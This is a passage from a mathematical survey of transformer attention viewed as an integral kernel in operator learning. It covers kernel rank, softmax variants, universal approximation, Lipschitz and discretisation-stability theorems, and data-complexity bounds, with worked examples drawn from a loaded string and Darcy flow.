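Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, built the difference into the network by having some heads output each token's value minus its attention-weighted average. When all 12 heads in each layer were of this kind, accuracy on the image-classification benchmark CIFAR-100 rose from 75.1% to 77.0%. Tokens of the same image also became more alike in the deeper layers of their ImageNet models, as diffusion would predict. They tested images and text, so the gains may not carry over to operator learning.

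"Diffusion" is only accurate under a symmetry condition. *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (2023) derives attention as one step of gradient descent on the energy

$$J(v)=\frac12\int\!\!\int k(x,y)\,|v(x)-v(y)|^2\,dx\,dy,$$

which is small when points with a large k between them have similar values. The gradient of this energy depends only on the sum k(x,y) + k(y,x), so swapping x and y makes no difference. The exponentiated scores in attention have this symmetry if queries and keys use the same matrix, but standard transformers use two different ones.

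Lin and colleagues give a more general condition. The weights must be reversible, meaning that some density π satisfies π(x)κ(x,y) = π(y)κ(y,x), and the matrices M_h must combine into length-preserving maps, with the map from x to y the inverse of the map from y to x. Otherwise the layer can transport its input as well as spread it out. For example, a head that averages over the interval of length 0.1 to the left of each point maps v(y) = y to x − 0.05 away from the left end, which shifts the profile to the right by 0.05.

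### Rank

The rank of a kernel is the smallest number of terms of the form a(x)b(y) needed to write it as a sum. A head without softmax has the kernel q(x)·k(y). If the keys have m components, this dot product is a sum of m such terms, so the kernel's rank is at most m.

The sine series for the string's Green's function has infinitely many terms, so the kernel has infinite rank. Its eigenvalues are 1/(k²π²), and the best rank-r approximation keeps the first r terms. The worst-case error (the operator norm of the remainder) is the largest omitted eigenvalue, 1/((r + 1)²π²), or 1/(r + 1)² relative to the first eigenvalue. The slope kernel's singular values, 1/(kπ), fall more slowly, so its relative error is 1/(r + 1).

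| Rank r | Error for the sag | Error for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 20% |
| 9 | 1% | 10% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 3% |

These percentages compare the error with the largest response the operator can give to a load of the same size, so the error relative to a particular load's own response can exceed 4%. For the load sin(5πx), the rank-4 approximation returns zero, an error of 100%, but the sag for that load is small.

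Many fast designs rely on this decay. In *Simple yet Effective*, Yang, Xin and colleagues (2026) plot the Green's function of the same one-dimensional equation and its rapidly falling singular values. They write several kinds of layer in one template, which compresses the samples into M latent tokens, mixes those tokens, and expands them back to the sample points. The resulting kernel has rank at most M. A Fourier neural operator compresses and expands with fixed waves. Softmax-free attention uses the keys and queries for these steps, so M is the length of a key vector.

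*Functional Attention* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the n × n matrix of softmax weights with a k × k matrix between two learned sets of basis functions. The method fits this matrix by regularised least squares to map the coefficients of the keys to those of the queries. The resulting kernel has rank at most k.

Softmax-free layers have another limit besides rank. Yang, Xue and Liu (2025) argue in *SUPRA* that Galerkin-type attention only produces combinations of its input channels. If the channels are 1, x and f, then for the load f = 1 every output is a straight line in x, so the layer cannot produce a parabola at any key length. A pointwise network before the layer can fix this by adding channels such as x².

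SUPRA instead uses a fixed set of smooth functions, the eigenfunctions of the Laplace operator on the domain, and learns a matrix that acts on their coefficients. On a string with pinned ends, these functions are the sines above, and a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(k²π²) reproduces G with a relative error of about 0.02% for 64 functions. SUPRA's tokens are whole functions, so with one input function the only attention weight is 1, and the value matrix produces all the nonlocal behavior.

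Softmax heads escape the rank limit because they exponentiate the scores. Even with keys of length 1, the score xy becomes

$$e^{xy}=1+xy+\frac{(xy)^2}{2}+\cdots,$$

which never ends, although the later terms are tiny on the unit interval. Keys of length 2 are enough for a kernel whose rank is high in practice too. Expanding the square gives −λ(x − y)² = −λx² + 2λxy − λy². The term −λx² is the same for every y, so the softmax cancels it. The query (2λx, −λ) and the key (y, y²) supply the rest. The result is a Gaussian bump centred at x, as narrow as one likes, and a narrow bump needs many terms.

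For a softmax head, the key length limits the rank of the scores instead. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the key length is at least the number of tokens n and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for any positive weights that sum to one for each query, some query and key matrices produce them. The proof takes the logarithms of the desired weights as the scores and solves for matrices that give those scores.

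The theorem's guarantee fails when the head size is smaller than the number of tokens. In one counterexample, the head size is 1 and the two tokens are 1 and 0. The token 0 has a zero query, so it must give both tokens equal weight. On a grid of 8,192 points, the theorem would require a head size of 8,192, far larger than any used in practice.

But that requirement is for reproducing arbitrary weights exactly. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a proof that a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens is enough when the error and the number of nonzero weights per query are fixed. The smooth or concentrated kernels of physical problems are closer to this case. For the triangle density p, short keys should mainly round off the peak, because log p has a kink at y = x that no finite sum of smooth terms can reproduce.

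Score rank can still matter in practice. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers could not solve a regression task, which required inferring the rule from examples in the input, unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. In operator learning, a sample of a function often has only a few input dimensions (its position and one or two values), so this bottleneck should be milder.

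### Operators without a bounded kernel

Some operators have no bounded kernel of any rank. The simplest is the identity. Let f be a bump of height 1 and width ε. If |K| is at most M, the integral of K against f is at most Mε, which tends to 0 as the bump narrows, but the identity returns 1 at the top of the bump.

If attention scores lie between −S and S, the kernel never exceeds e^{2S}/|D|. On a coarse grid, a head can still give nearly all of its weight to the query's own token. For example, if the query's own score is 5 and all the others are −5, the token gets 99.6% of the weight among 100 points, 73% among 8,192 points and 2% among a million. As the grid is refined, the head goes from nearly copying its input to nearly averaging it over all points.

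The residual connection supplies the identity exactly at any resolution. *ITNet* (Dhor, Mondal and Chen, 2026) includes a separate matrix in its integral layer so that the layer reduces to the identity when its kernel is zero. Cao notes that attention with its residual connection has the form of a Fredholm equation of the second kind, an integral equation in which a function appears both on its own and under the integral.

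Derivatives are harder because the residual path does not supply them. The slope of the narrow bump is about 1/ε, which grows as the bump narrows. Two heads can form a difference quotient by averaging the input near x + δ and near x − δ, subtracting, and dividing by 2δ. This works only for inputs that vary little over a distance δ, and a smaller δ needs a larger multiplier. The limitation matters when recovering the string's load from its sag, since f = −u''.

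Fractional derivatives combine the two cases. For an exponent s between 0 and 1, the fractional Laplacian on a line is

$$(-\Delta)^s u(x)=C_s\int \frac{u(x)-u(y)}{|x-y|^{1+2s}}\,dy,$$

where C_s is a constant. The formula has the difference form of nonlocal diffusion, but the total weight near y = x is infinite, so it cannot be normalised to one. Leaving out all y within ε of x makes the total finite, at ε^{−2s}/s. One head can then provide the average of u(y), the residual path provides u(x), and a multiplier provides the total weight, which is 200 for s = 1/2 and ε = 0.01.

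Bounded kernels can still approximate some operators with unbounded kernels as closely as needed. In three dimensions, the free-space Green's function of −Δu = f is 1/(4π|x − y|), which is infinite at y = x but has a finite integral around that point. Setting it to zero within distance ε of x gives a bounded kernel and changes the solution by at most ε²/2 times the maximum of |f|. For ε = 0.1 and |f| ≤ 1, the change is at most 0.005.

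### Kernels that depend on position only

In Kovachki and colleagues' derivation, the scores depend on v(x) and v(y) and not explicitly on x and y. Position-induced attention, which Chen and Wu proposed in 2024, does the opposite. *DUE* (2025), which presents a software library for learning unknown equations from data, gives the weights as

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(-\lambda\,|x_i-x_j|^2\right),$$

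with a single trainable number λ for each layer. This is the Gaussian from the rank argument, computed directly from the coordinates. Most of the weight falls within a distance 1/√λ of the query point. For λ = 100 in one dimension that distance is 0.1, and it contains 84% of the weight away from the ends. The output points need not be input points, so the layer can also move a function from one mesh to another.

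After training, the kernel is the same for every input, so the layer is linear in v. This suits the string, whose Green's function does not change with the load. For Darcy's equation, whose map from permeability to pressure is nonlinear, the pointwise networks between layers have to produce the nonlinearity. *Positional Attention* (2024), which studies transformers on algorithmic tasks, reports that computing attention weights from position encodings alone does not reduce expressive power, but requires extra depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

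### Replacing the softmax

The softmax is also the solution of a small optimisation problem, and changing the problem changes the kernel. Let μ be the distribution of the sample points, with weight Δ_j on sample j, and let s(y) be the score of the point y for a given query. Mis and colleagues start from a formula that they credit to Niculae and Blondel (2017):

$$\min_{\kappa}\;\left\{-\int s(y)\,\kappa(dy)+\mathrm{KL}(\kappa\,\|\,\mu)\right\}.$$

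The minimum is over all probability distributions κ on the sample points. The score term alone would put all the weight on the point with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far κ is from μ, pulls the weight back towards the distribution of the samples.

The KL term is the integral of ρ log ρ with respect to μ, where ρ is the density of κ relative to μ. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the weights sum to one, gives log ρ(y) = s(y) + constant. Hence ρ(y) is proportional to e^{s(y)}, and sample j gets a weight proportional to Δ_j e^{s_j}, which is softmax attention with the quadrature weights Δ_j included.

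Mis and colleagues then replace KL with other divergences. The density becomes h(t) with t = b + s(y), where b is the number that makes the weights sum to one and h depends on the divergence. In the table, the subscript + means that negative numbers become zero.

| Penalty | Density h(t) | Known as |
|---|---|---|
| KL | e^t | softmax |
| Pearson χ² | (1 + t)₊ | sparsemax |
| Tsallis, q > 1 | [1 + (q − 1)t]₊^{1/(q − 1)} | entmax |
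| Shifted entropy, a > 0 | [(1 + a)e^t − a]₊ | no established name |
| Quadratic plus reverse KL | t + √(1 + t²) | no established name |

For three equally weighted samples with scores 2, 1 and 0, the χ² penalty gives weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whereas softmax gives the last sample about 0.09. Exact zeros are useful for the string, because a density of the form (1 + t)₊ can vanish at the pegs with finite scores. However, the rank limit returns wherever no weight is clipped to zero. There, the density is the score plus a term that depends only on x, so its rank is at most one more than the key length.

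For functions, it matters that the penalty is measured relative to μ. The original sparsemax formula penalises the weights themselves, so duplicating samples can change its result. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, it gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If every sample appears twice, the function is unchanged, but the two copies with score 1 now get all the weight. The version of Mis and colleagues gives each score the same total weight in both cases, as softmax does. They also prove that, under conditions on the scores and on h, the resulting kernels change only slightly when the sampling does, and that networks of stable kernels of this general type can represent a broad class of operators exactly.

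Every kernel in the table is still nonnegative with a total weight of one, so none turns a constant load into a parabola without rescaling. Mis and colleagues also consider a penalty on how far the weight moves across the domain. With a suitable score, this penalty yields a kernel that evaluates the input at one shifted point, which no bounded kernel can do.

Dhor and colleagues drop the constraints. Their kernel is a small neural network that takes x, y, their difference and distance, and the features at both points, and returns a matrix whose entries can be positive or negative. It could represent G directly, including its total weight. Evaluating it for all pairs of n points with d channels takes on the order of n²d² operations, so for longer inputs they sample the points or factor the kernel into low-rank pieces.

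They also state that softmax attention is an exact special case of their layer. The claim fails as written because the kernel receives features from only two points, the same limitation that led Kovachki and colleagues to extend their framework. This is easy to fix. The numerator and denominator of softmax attention are each an integral with a pairwise kernel, so the layer can compute them in separate channels, and a pointwise network can then divide one by the other.

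## Approximation theorems for deep attention networks

A single attention head can only average its values with positive weights. A full transformer has many heads, with pointwise networks before and after each layer, so limits on one kernel need not limit the network. The standard theorem about such networks is universal approximation. For any continuous operator, compact set of input functions and tolerance ε, some network in the family approximates the operator with an error of at most ε on every input in the set. The network may depend on all three.

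### Transformer neural operators

Calvello and colleagues prove universal approximation for a small transformer. A pointwise network first maps (u(x), x) to a vector v(x). One attention head and one feed-forward network follow, each with a residual connection, and a last pointwise network maps (v(x), x) to the output. The domain D must be bounded, without cusps on its boundary, and the activation function must be smooth, non-polynomial and Lipschitz (its slope is bounded). Let 𝒢 be a continuous operator between spaces of functions with s and s′ continuous derivatives, and let B be a compact set of inputs. Then for every ε > 0 there are parameters θ such that

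$$\sup_{u\in B}\bigl\|\mathcal G(u)-\mathcal G_\theta(u)\bigr\|_{C^{s'}}\le\varepsilon.$$

The norm includes derivatives up to order s′, so for s′ = 1 the network approximates both the string's sag and its slope. A second version of the theorem uses Sobolev spaces, which measure a function's size by integrals instead of maxima. This version covers compact sets of bounded functions with jumps, such as the piecewise constant permeabilities that the convergence theorem for continuum attention excludes.

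The proof uses the constant attention kernel that results from setting W_Q and W_K to zero. With W_V set to the identity and a suitable choice of feed-forward weights, the block reduces to

$$v(x)\;\mapsto\;\sigma\!\left(W v(x)+b+\frac{1}{|D|}\int_D v(y)\,dy\right).$$

An existing theorem about this averaging layer then finishes the argument.

The network in the theorem differs from the ones that Calvello and colleagues train. It has no layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, and its residual connections contain two free matrices. The proof sets one of them to zero, while the experiments fix both to the identity. The proof looks easy to adapt to both differences. The input network can leave some channels empty and the value matrix can write the averages into them, so an ordinary residual connection leaves the averages unchanged. If each token also carries two channels fixed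 at 1 and −1, a later pointwise network can compute how normalisation rescaled the token and undo it.

### A plain average is enough

The theorem behind the proof comes from *Nonlocality and Nonlinearity Implies Universality in Operator Learning* (Lanthaler, Li and Stuart, 2023), which studies how much nonlocality a universal architecture needs. Pointwise networks alone are highly nonlinear, but they can't approximate the shift that maps u(x) to u(x + h), because each output depends on the input at only one point. Adding a single average over the domain makes them universal. Lanthaler and colleagues call the resulting network, with one hidden layer of the form above, the averaging neural operator.

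The proof has three steps:

1. A continuous operator turns a compact set of inputs into a compact set of outputs, so a finite number of fixed functions η₁, …, η_J can approximate all the outputs. The operator is then close to the sum of α_j(u)η_j(x), where each α_j(u) is a single number that depends on the whole input.
2. A pointwise network, an average over the domain and a second pointwise network together approximate the numbers α_j(u).
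3. An ordinary network takes these numbers and the position x, and approximates the sum.

In the string problem, for example, the first pointwise network can compute √2 sin(kπy)·f(y) for k = 1, …, J because it receives both f(y) and y. Averaging over y gives the coefficients c_k, and the output network computes the sum of c_k·√2 sin(kπx)/(kπ)² over k. Galerkin-type attention can produce the same series, but here the pointwise networks compute the sines and the attention kernel is constant.

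The same approach works for nonlinear operators, because the second pointwise network can combine the averages in any way. One example is Darcy's equation in one dimension, −(a u′)′ = 1, with u zero at both ends. Integrating once gives a u′ = c − y. Since u is zero at both ends, c must equal the average of y/a(y) divided by the average of 1/a(y). The first pointwise network computes y/a(y) and 1/a(y), the layer averages each of them, and the second network divides the first average by the second.

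The coordinates are essential here too, because without them the averages would record how often each load value occurs but not where.

The theorem applies to any architecture that can compute a plain average. Lanthaler and colleagues use this to prove universality for general neural operators, for low-rank ones (if the rank is at least the number of channels), and for several designs built on wavelets or on eigenfunctions of the Laplace operator. The Fourier neural operator is universal even if it keeps only its constant mode. Earlier proofs for that architecture increased accuracy by adding Fourier modes, as classical spectral methods do, whereas this one adds channels.

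Universality is therefore a weak argument for attention, since it also holds for networks with no input-dependent kernel. Attention may still be useful, because a constant kernel may need far more channels than an adaptive one, and the theorem doesn't cover this. Researchers test it by experiment, for example by removing the attention from Transolver, a transformer for physical simulations.

### Functions as measures on their graphs

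The averaging proof starts from functions and doesn't use samples. *Function graph transformers universally approximate operators between function spaces* (Furuya, Mis and colleagues, 2026) represents both functions and lists of tokens as probability distributions. For a function h, this is the graph measure γ_h, the distribution of the pair (x, h(x)) when x is drawn uniformly from the domain. All its mass lies on the graph of h. For a list of N tokens (x_j, h(x_j)), it is the distribution with mass 1/N on each token.

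The Wasserstein distance W₁ between two such distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must be moved to turn one into the other. If the sample points fill the domain evenly, the token distribution converges to γ_h in this distance.

An attention layer acts on both kinds of distribution in the same way, by averaging over the distribution and moving each token. The result may not be the graph of a function. For example, a layer that moves the position x to |2x − 1| sends the tokens at 0.25 and 0.75 both to 0.5, so that position can end up with two different values.

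A function graph transformer prevents this. Each token keeps its position (more generally, a one-to-one, volume-preserving map may move it), and its new value depends on that position and the whole distribution, but not on the token's old value. If two noisy sensors at the same point read 1.0 and 1.2, their tokens get the same new value. Ignoring the old value loses no information when the input is the graph of a function h, because the distribution and the position already determine h(x). Furuya and colleagues prove that any continuous layer that turns graphs into graphs has an equivalent layer of this form if its outputs share a Lipschitz bound.

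Their first approximation theorem shows that standard softmax layers and pointwise networks can approximate such a map to within any ε in W₁ distance, for every input distribution at once. The number of channels is fixed, and the accuracy comes from depth. Besides its position, each token carries 4d + 4n numbers, where d is the dimension of the domain and n the number of values per point, which is 8 for the string. The averaging neural operator instead has one hidden layer and as many channels as the accuracy requires.

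To get from layers to operators, Furuya and colleagues construct a map that fits a smooth function to the samples by penalised least squares, applies the target operator A to that function, and evaluates the result at x. This map is continuous in the token distribution, so by the first theorem a transformer can approximate it. Because the construction uses A itself, it does not indicate how a trained network might compute A. A variant takes samples on one domain and gives outputs at query points on another, as cross-attention does.

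**Rough inputs.** The second theorem measures inputs in a Sobolev space of negative order, H^{−s}. Fast oscillations count for less in this space, where the norm of sin(kπx) shrinks roughly like k^{−s}. Some members of the space are too rough to sample. For example, if a unit weight hangs at one point of the string, randomly placed sensors miss it and all read zero. Furuya and colleagues therefore smooth the input over a small width τ before sampling it, and let τ go to zero at the end.

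The theorem covers only part of H^{−s}. Its inputs must be limits, in H^{−s}, of continuous functions with values between −L and L for a fixed L, so the inputs are themselves functions with values in that range. This excludes the point weight, because its smoothed version has a height of about 1/τ, which exceeds any L once τ is small enough. The theorem does include every bounded function with jumps.

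The operator must also be continuous in the same weak norm, which excludes Darcy's equation even in one dimension. Let the permeability alternate between 3 and 12 on finer and finer stripes of equal width. In H^{−s} these functions converge to the constant 7.5. The pressures converge to the solution for a constant permeability of 4.8, the harmonic mean, because the less permeable stripes contribute most of the resistance. With f = 1 the highest pressure tends to 0.0260, instead of the 0.0167 given by a permeability of 7.5. Calvello and colleagues' Sobolev version avoids this problem because it allows stronger norms in which the striped functions don't converge to their average.

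Convergence holds for each input separately, which is weaker than a single error bound for a set of inputs. The limits are also nested, with the depth going to infinity first, then the number of tokens, and then the smoothing widths going to zero. Furuya and colleagues give no rates for any of these limits and list this among their limitations.

### How smooth softmax attention is

Samples of a function are never exact, so it matters how much the output changes when the tokens change slightly. The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If it is infinite, even arbitrarily small errors in the samples can be amplified by an arbitrarily large factor.

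*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) first showed that softmax attention has an infinite Lipschitz constant when token size is unbounded. An example with three tokens, 0, R and −R, shows why. With one channel and the query, key and value matrices all equal to 1, the output at the first token is 0 by symmetry. For R = 10, moving this token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output to 5.8. For R = 100, moving it to 0.01 changes the output to 57.5. The ratio of output change to input change grows from 58 to 5,750, in proportion to R².

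If all tokens lie within a distance R of zero, the constant is finite. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved this by treating attention as an integral operator on measures, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, examined how large the constant gets. They give two upper bounds. With A the product of the key and query matrices, including the factor 1/√m, and n the number of tokens, the constant is at most

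$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}\qquad\text{and at most}\qquad \|W_V\|\,\bigl(1+3\|A\|R^2\bigr)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

For matrices of norm 1, the bounds have these values:

| R | First bound, 8,192 tokens | Second bound, any number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 30 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 39,000 |
| 3 | 2,830 | 1.8 billion |

The first bound is often much better for a given grid, but it grows like √n and so becomes infinite as the grid is refined. Only the second bound stays finite in that limit, so only it applies to operators on functions. Castin and colleagues construct inputs that come close to the second bound, with one token in one place and all the others together in another, which shows that its exponential growth isn't an artefact of the proof.

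For example, suppose a function has the value 3 at 8,103 grid points and the value 6 at one more, again with all matrices equal to 1. For a query at 3, the sample with value 6 has score 18 and each of the others has score 9. Since e⁹ is about 8,103, the sample with value 6 gets half of the weight. If its value changes by 0.01, the outputs at all the other points change by about 0.0275. The average input change over the grid is only about a millionth, so the amplification is about 22,000.

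Trained models behave better than the worst case, at least on text. Castin and colleagues measured the constant in attention layers of the language model BERT and of a randomly initialised GPT-2. It grew roughly like n^{1/4} on ordinary text and like √n on inputs built to be difficult. In a pretrained GPT-2 the growth could be faster than √n, apparently because longer texts led to larger tokens. They also estimated the exponent for pretrained models on real data and got values in the hundreds, which makes the second bound useless in practice, although it is the one that matters in the limit. These measurements used language models and at most 100 tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about transformers trained on functions.

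Several designs keep the constant bounded. Layer normalisation confines the tokens to a region whose size depends only on its own learned parameters. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) reports that scores based on the squared distance between tokens, instead of their dot product, give a uniform bound without any limit on token size. Attention weights that depend only on position avoid the problem, since the weights do not change when the values do.

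### Stability under resampling

Mis and colleagues build a theory of operator learning on this kind of bound. They represent an input as a distribution μ of tokens, as Furuya and colleagues do, but each token can have its own mass, so quadrature weights fit in naturally. A network 𝒩 maps μ and an output position x to a value. It is uniformly discretisation stable on a set S of distributions if there are constants C > 0 and 0 < β ≤ 1 such that

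$$\sup_x\,\bigl|\mathcal N(\mu,x)-\mathcal N(\nu,x)\bigr|\le C\,W_1(\mu,\nu)^{\beta}\qquad\text{for all }\mu,\nu\in S.$$

For β = 1 this is a Lipschitz bound, and smaller β allow a weaker, Hölder-type bound.

For example, let v(y) = y on [0, 1], sampled at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. With equal weights, the distance between the samples and the graph measure is 0.31. The trapezoid rule's weights reduce this to 0.18, but better placed samples help more, since five samples, one in the middle of each fifth of the interval, would reduce it to 0.07.

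Besides convergence under refinement, the definition guarantees that a network's error on a test grid is at most its error on the training grid plus C times a power of the distance between the two samplings. The same bound covers noisy measurements, since noise also shifts the token distribution. Calvello and colleagues' convergence theorem does not provide such a bound.

The string's solution operator satisfies the condition because the sag at x is the average of G(x,y)·f(y) over the tokens, and this average changes at a bounded rate as a token's position or value changes. For loads between −1 and 1, β = 1 and C = 1.03 suffice. The guarantee is cautious. For the load f(y) = y, whose largest sag is 0.064, about 570 evenly spaced samples are needed to bring the bound below 1% of that sag.

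A Markov kernel network generalises the transformer. In each layer, a head computes a probability distribution over the current tokens and returns the average of a value function under that distribution. The distribution may depend on the query and on all the tokens. A pointwise "mixer" combines the query token with the heads' outputs. After the last layer, a decoder of the same form gives the output at any x. The network is a transformer when the distributions are softmax. If every head uses the token distribution itself, the heads take plain averages, and with suitable values and mixers the network is a Fourier neural operator.

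The network is stable if its pointwise parts are Lipschitz and each head's attention distribution satisfies a Hölder bound in the Wasserstein distance W₁. Softmax satisfies this bound with exponent β = 1 when the scores are bounded. However, for scores between −S and S, the constant in the bound contains the factor e^{2S}, which is about 22,000 for S = 5.

Mis and colleagues prove that every stable network is uniformly discretisation stable. The proof follows a change in the tokens through the network, one layer at a time. The constants accumulate, so a factor of 30 per layer would become 729 million after six layers. The exponents multiply, so two layers with exponent 1/2 give a total exponent of 1/4, and samples 16 times closer to the true graph only halve the bound.

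Their main theorem is the converse. Every map that is uniformly discretisation stable on a suitable set S is exactly equal, on S, to a stable Markov kernel network. The proof uses one hidden layer and a decoder. The hidden layer uses plain averages to compute the mean and variance of the token positions, then rescales the positions to have mean 0 and variance 1.

On the interval from 0 to 1, with evenly spread samples, the rescaled position is ψ(y) = √12·(y − 1/2). Suppose the correct output at x is u(x). The decoder then uses the density

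$$K(x,y)=1+u(x)\,\psi(y),$$

with ψ as the value. The density integrates to one because ψ has mean zero, and it stays positive if u(x) is small (the proof rescales u to ensure this). The average of ψ under the density is u(x) times the variance of ψ, which is exactly u(x).

For the string under the load f = 1, the density at x = 1/2 is a straight line that rises from 0.78 at the left end to 1.22 at the right end, whereas the Green's function has a peak at x = 1/2. The network gives the exact sag because the sag is already built into the kernel, and the theorem gives no method for computing the sag. The theorem characterises which maps the class contains, but it is much less informative about how a useful network would represent them.

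The rescaling fails if all tokens sit at one position, since the variance is then zero. To rule this out, for some ε > 0, the W₁ distance between the distribution of the sample positions and any point mass must exceed ε for every member of S. Evenly spread samples on [0, 1] are at a distance of at least 1/4 from any point mass, so they meet this condition for any ε < 1/4.

A counterexample shows that the theorem needs some such condition. Let 𝒩(μ, x) be the square root of the average token position. This map is uniformly discretisation stable on all distributions, with β = 1/2. For evenly spread samples it always returns 1/√2. If all samples sit at the point t, it returns √t, which is infinitely steep at t = 0. In that case a stable network has access only to the value at t, so each of its heads returns a Lipschitz function of t. The whole network is then a composition of Lipschitz functions,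 which cannot equal √t near zero. Excluding such distributions matters little in practice, because functions are not normally predicted from measurements at a single place.

The condition on the target operator is more restrictive. Darcy's equation in two dimensions violates it if the permeability can be any function with values between 3 and 12. For example, the permeability could alternate between 3 and 12 in equally wide stripes, either vertical or horizontal. As the stripes get thinner, the graph measures for the two orientations get arbitrarily close, because in both cases half the tokens near every point have the value 3 and half have the value 12. The pressures stay different because fluid flows more easily along the stripes than across them. So no uniformly discretisation stable network can be accurate on all such inputs.

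This problem disappears on a compact set of permeabilities, which excludes ever finer stripes. Mis and colleagues show that uniformly stable maps can approximate any continuous operator on a compact set of inputs to within any chosen error. Their proof constructs a kind of lookup table, which stores the outputs for finitely many inputs and mixes them with weights that depend on how close the new graph measure is to each stored one. The constant C may grow as the permitted error shrinks, so a more accurate map may be less stable.

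Mis and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't identify which networks suit a given task or which are efficient to implement. Because the proof needs only two layers, it also can't explain why depth is useful in practice. The kernels it produces may be complicated.

### Size, training and data

None of these theorems bounds the number of parameters. In the averaging neural operator, the number J of output functions reflects how complex the outputs are, and the number of channels reflects how much of the input the network must retain, but the theorem does not quantify either. Lanthaler and colleagues describe a theory of the computation needed for a given error as very difficult to obtain, and at the time it existed only for special cases such as linear problems. Even linear operators differ greatly, since the string's slope needs far more terms than its sag for the same accuracy.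 In experiments with Fourier neural operators of equal size, Lanthaler and colleagues found that the best balance between channels and Fourier modes depends on the problem.

The theorems also show only that good parameters exist, and gradient descent may not find them. For example, Calvello and colleagues' proof sets W_Q and W_K to zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to each matrix is then also zero, because the score is a product of the two. A network that started there would keep taking plain averages throughout training, even if a different kernel would work better. Standard practice avoids this by starting from random matrices, but the theorem doesn't cover what training does from there.

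Universal approximation concerns the network's error on every input in the compact set, whereas training uses a finite number of examples. The inputs often come from a random distribution that isn't confined to any compact set, such as a Gaussian random field. Lanthaler and colleagues note that a cut-off argument extends universality to this case, with a small average error instead of a small worst-case error. Separate theorems address how quickly the error falls as the number of examples grows.

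Unlimited data would determine the string's Green's function but not the attention kernel, because networks with quite different attention kernels can reproduce the same sags.

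## Theorems on how much data is needed

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that a good network exists, but not that it can be found from a given finite number of examples. Lower bounds on the number of examples needed apply to every method, including transformers. They show that some operator in a class is hard to learn, but a particular equation may be much easier. Upper bounds give a number of examples that is sufficient, though far fewer may be enough in practice. When the two bounds match, they give the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce the worst-case error as the amount of data grows.

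The amount of data also depends on the target. Predicting the string's sag takes less data than recovering G, and with some kinds of load, no number of examples is enough to recover G.

### Why general operators need so much data

Many solution operators satisfy the mild assumption of being Lipschitz, meaning that their Lipschitz constant is finite. If a table stands just below the string, the string can sag only as far as the table. The map from load to sag is still Lipschitz, but it is no longer differentiable everywhere. Adcock, Maier and Parhi (2026), in *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning*, mention obstacle problems of this kind as a reason to study Lipschitz operators.

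Operators are hard to learn because their inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the inputs are random functions, each a sum of fixed basis functions with independent random coefficients, and the j-th coefficient has variance λ_j = j^{−τ} for some τ > 1. A method can use the first d coefficients and ignore the rest, which adds an error of order d^{−(τ−1)/2}. What remains is an ordinary regression problem in d variables, where the minimax error for Lipschitz functions is of order n^{−1/(d+2)} with n noisy examples. For a million examples, n^{−1/(d+2)} is 0.14 if d = 5 and 0.37 if d = 12. The number of coefficients that a method can usefully keep therefore grows only about as fast as log n. This is why the upper bound that Adcock and colleagues prove is of order (log n / log log n)^{−(τ−1)/2}.

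The proof of the lower bound uses many operators that n examples cannot tell apart. It divides a box in the space of the first d coefficients into cells. With d = 10 and cells one eighth as wide as the box, there are 8¹⁰ cells, or about a billion. Each candidate operator is zero except for small bumps in some of the cells, and the bumps are low enough to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. An example whose input falls in one cell gives no information about the bumps in the others. With a million examples, nearly all the cells contain no input, so any method has to guess the operator's values there.

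They conclude that the worst-case error falls more slowly than any negative power of n, however quickly the variances decay. For λ_j = j^{−τ} their bounds don't match, but they suspect that the true rate is (log n)^{−τ/2}. If so, the error for τ = 2 is proportional to 1/log n, and halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million. For variances that decay exponentially, like e^{−τj}, the bounds match, and the error behaves like exp(−C√(log n)) for some constant C. With C = 1, this is 0.072 for a thousand examples, 0.024 for a million and 0.005 for a trillion.

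Smoother operators have the same problem. If a function of d variables has k bounded derivatives, the classical error is n^{−k/(2k+d)}, which is far better than the Lipschitz rate when k is large compared with d. But d has to keep growing with n and eventually exceeds any fixed k. Adcock and colleagues show that their bounds keep the same form for every finite degree of smoothness, though the constants may change.

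Neither noise nor a poor choice of inputs is responsible for this limit. Brugiapaglia, Franco and Nelsen (2026), in *A short tour of operator learning theory*, state a theorem by Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mhaskar about exact data, for Gaussian inputs whose variances decay no faster than j^{−τ}. Whichever n inputs a method chooses, its worst-case error over operators with k bounded derivatives is at least a constant times

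$$(1+\log n)^{-k(\tau/2+3)}.$$

The theorem already holds for operators whose output is a constant function, so the difficulty comes from the inputs alone.

Network size has a similar limit. *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Lanthaler and Stuart that, for general Lipschitz maps from functions to numbers, the error of a network with N parameters cannot be guaranteed to fall faster than a power of 1/log N. If the error were proportional to 1/log N, halving it would require increasing the network from a million parameters to a trillion.

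### Operators that need less data

These limits apply to broad classes of operators, and narrower classes, the simplest being linear operators, avoid them. A linear operator on 10 coefficients is a 10 × 10 matrix, so there are 100 numbers to estimate instead of a billion cells to explore. Each example also gives information about the operator's values at other inputs.

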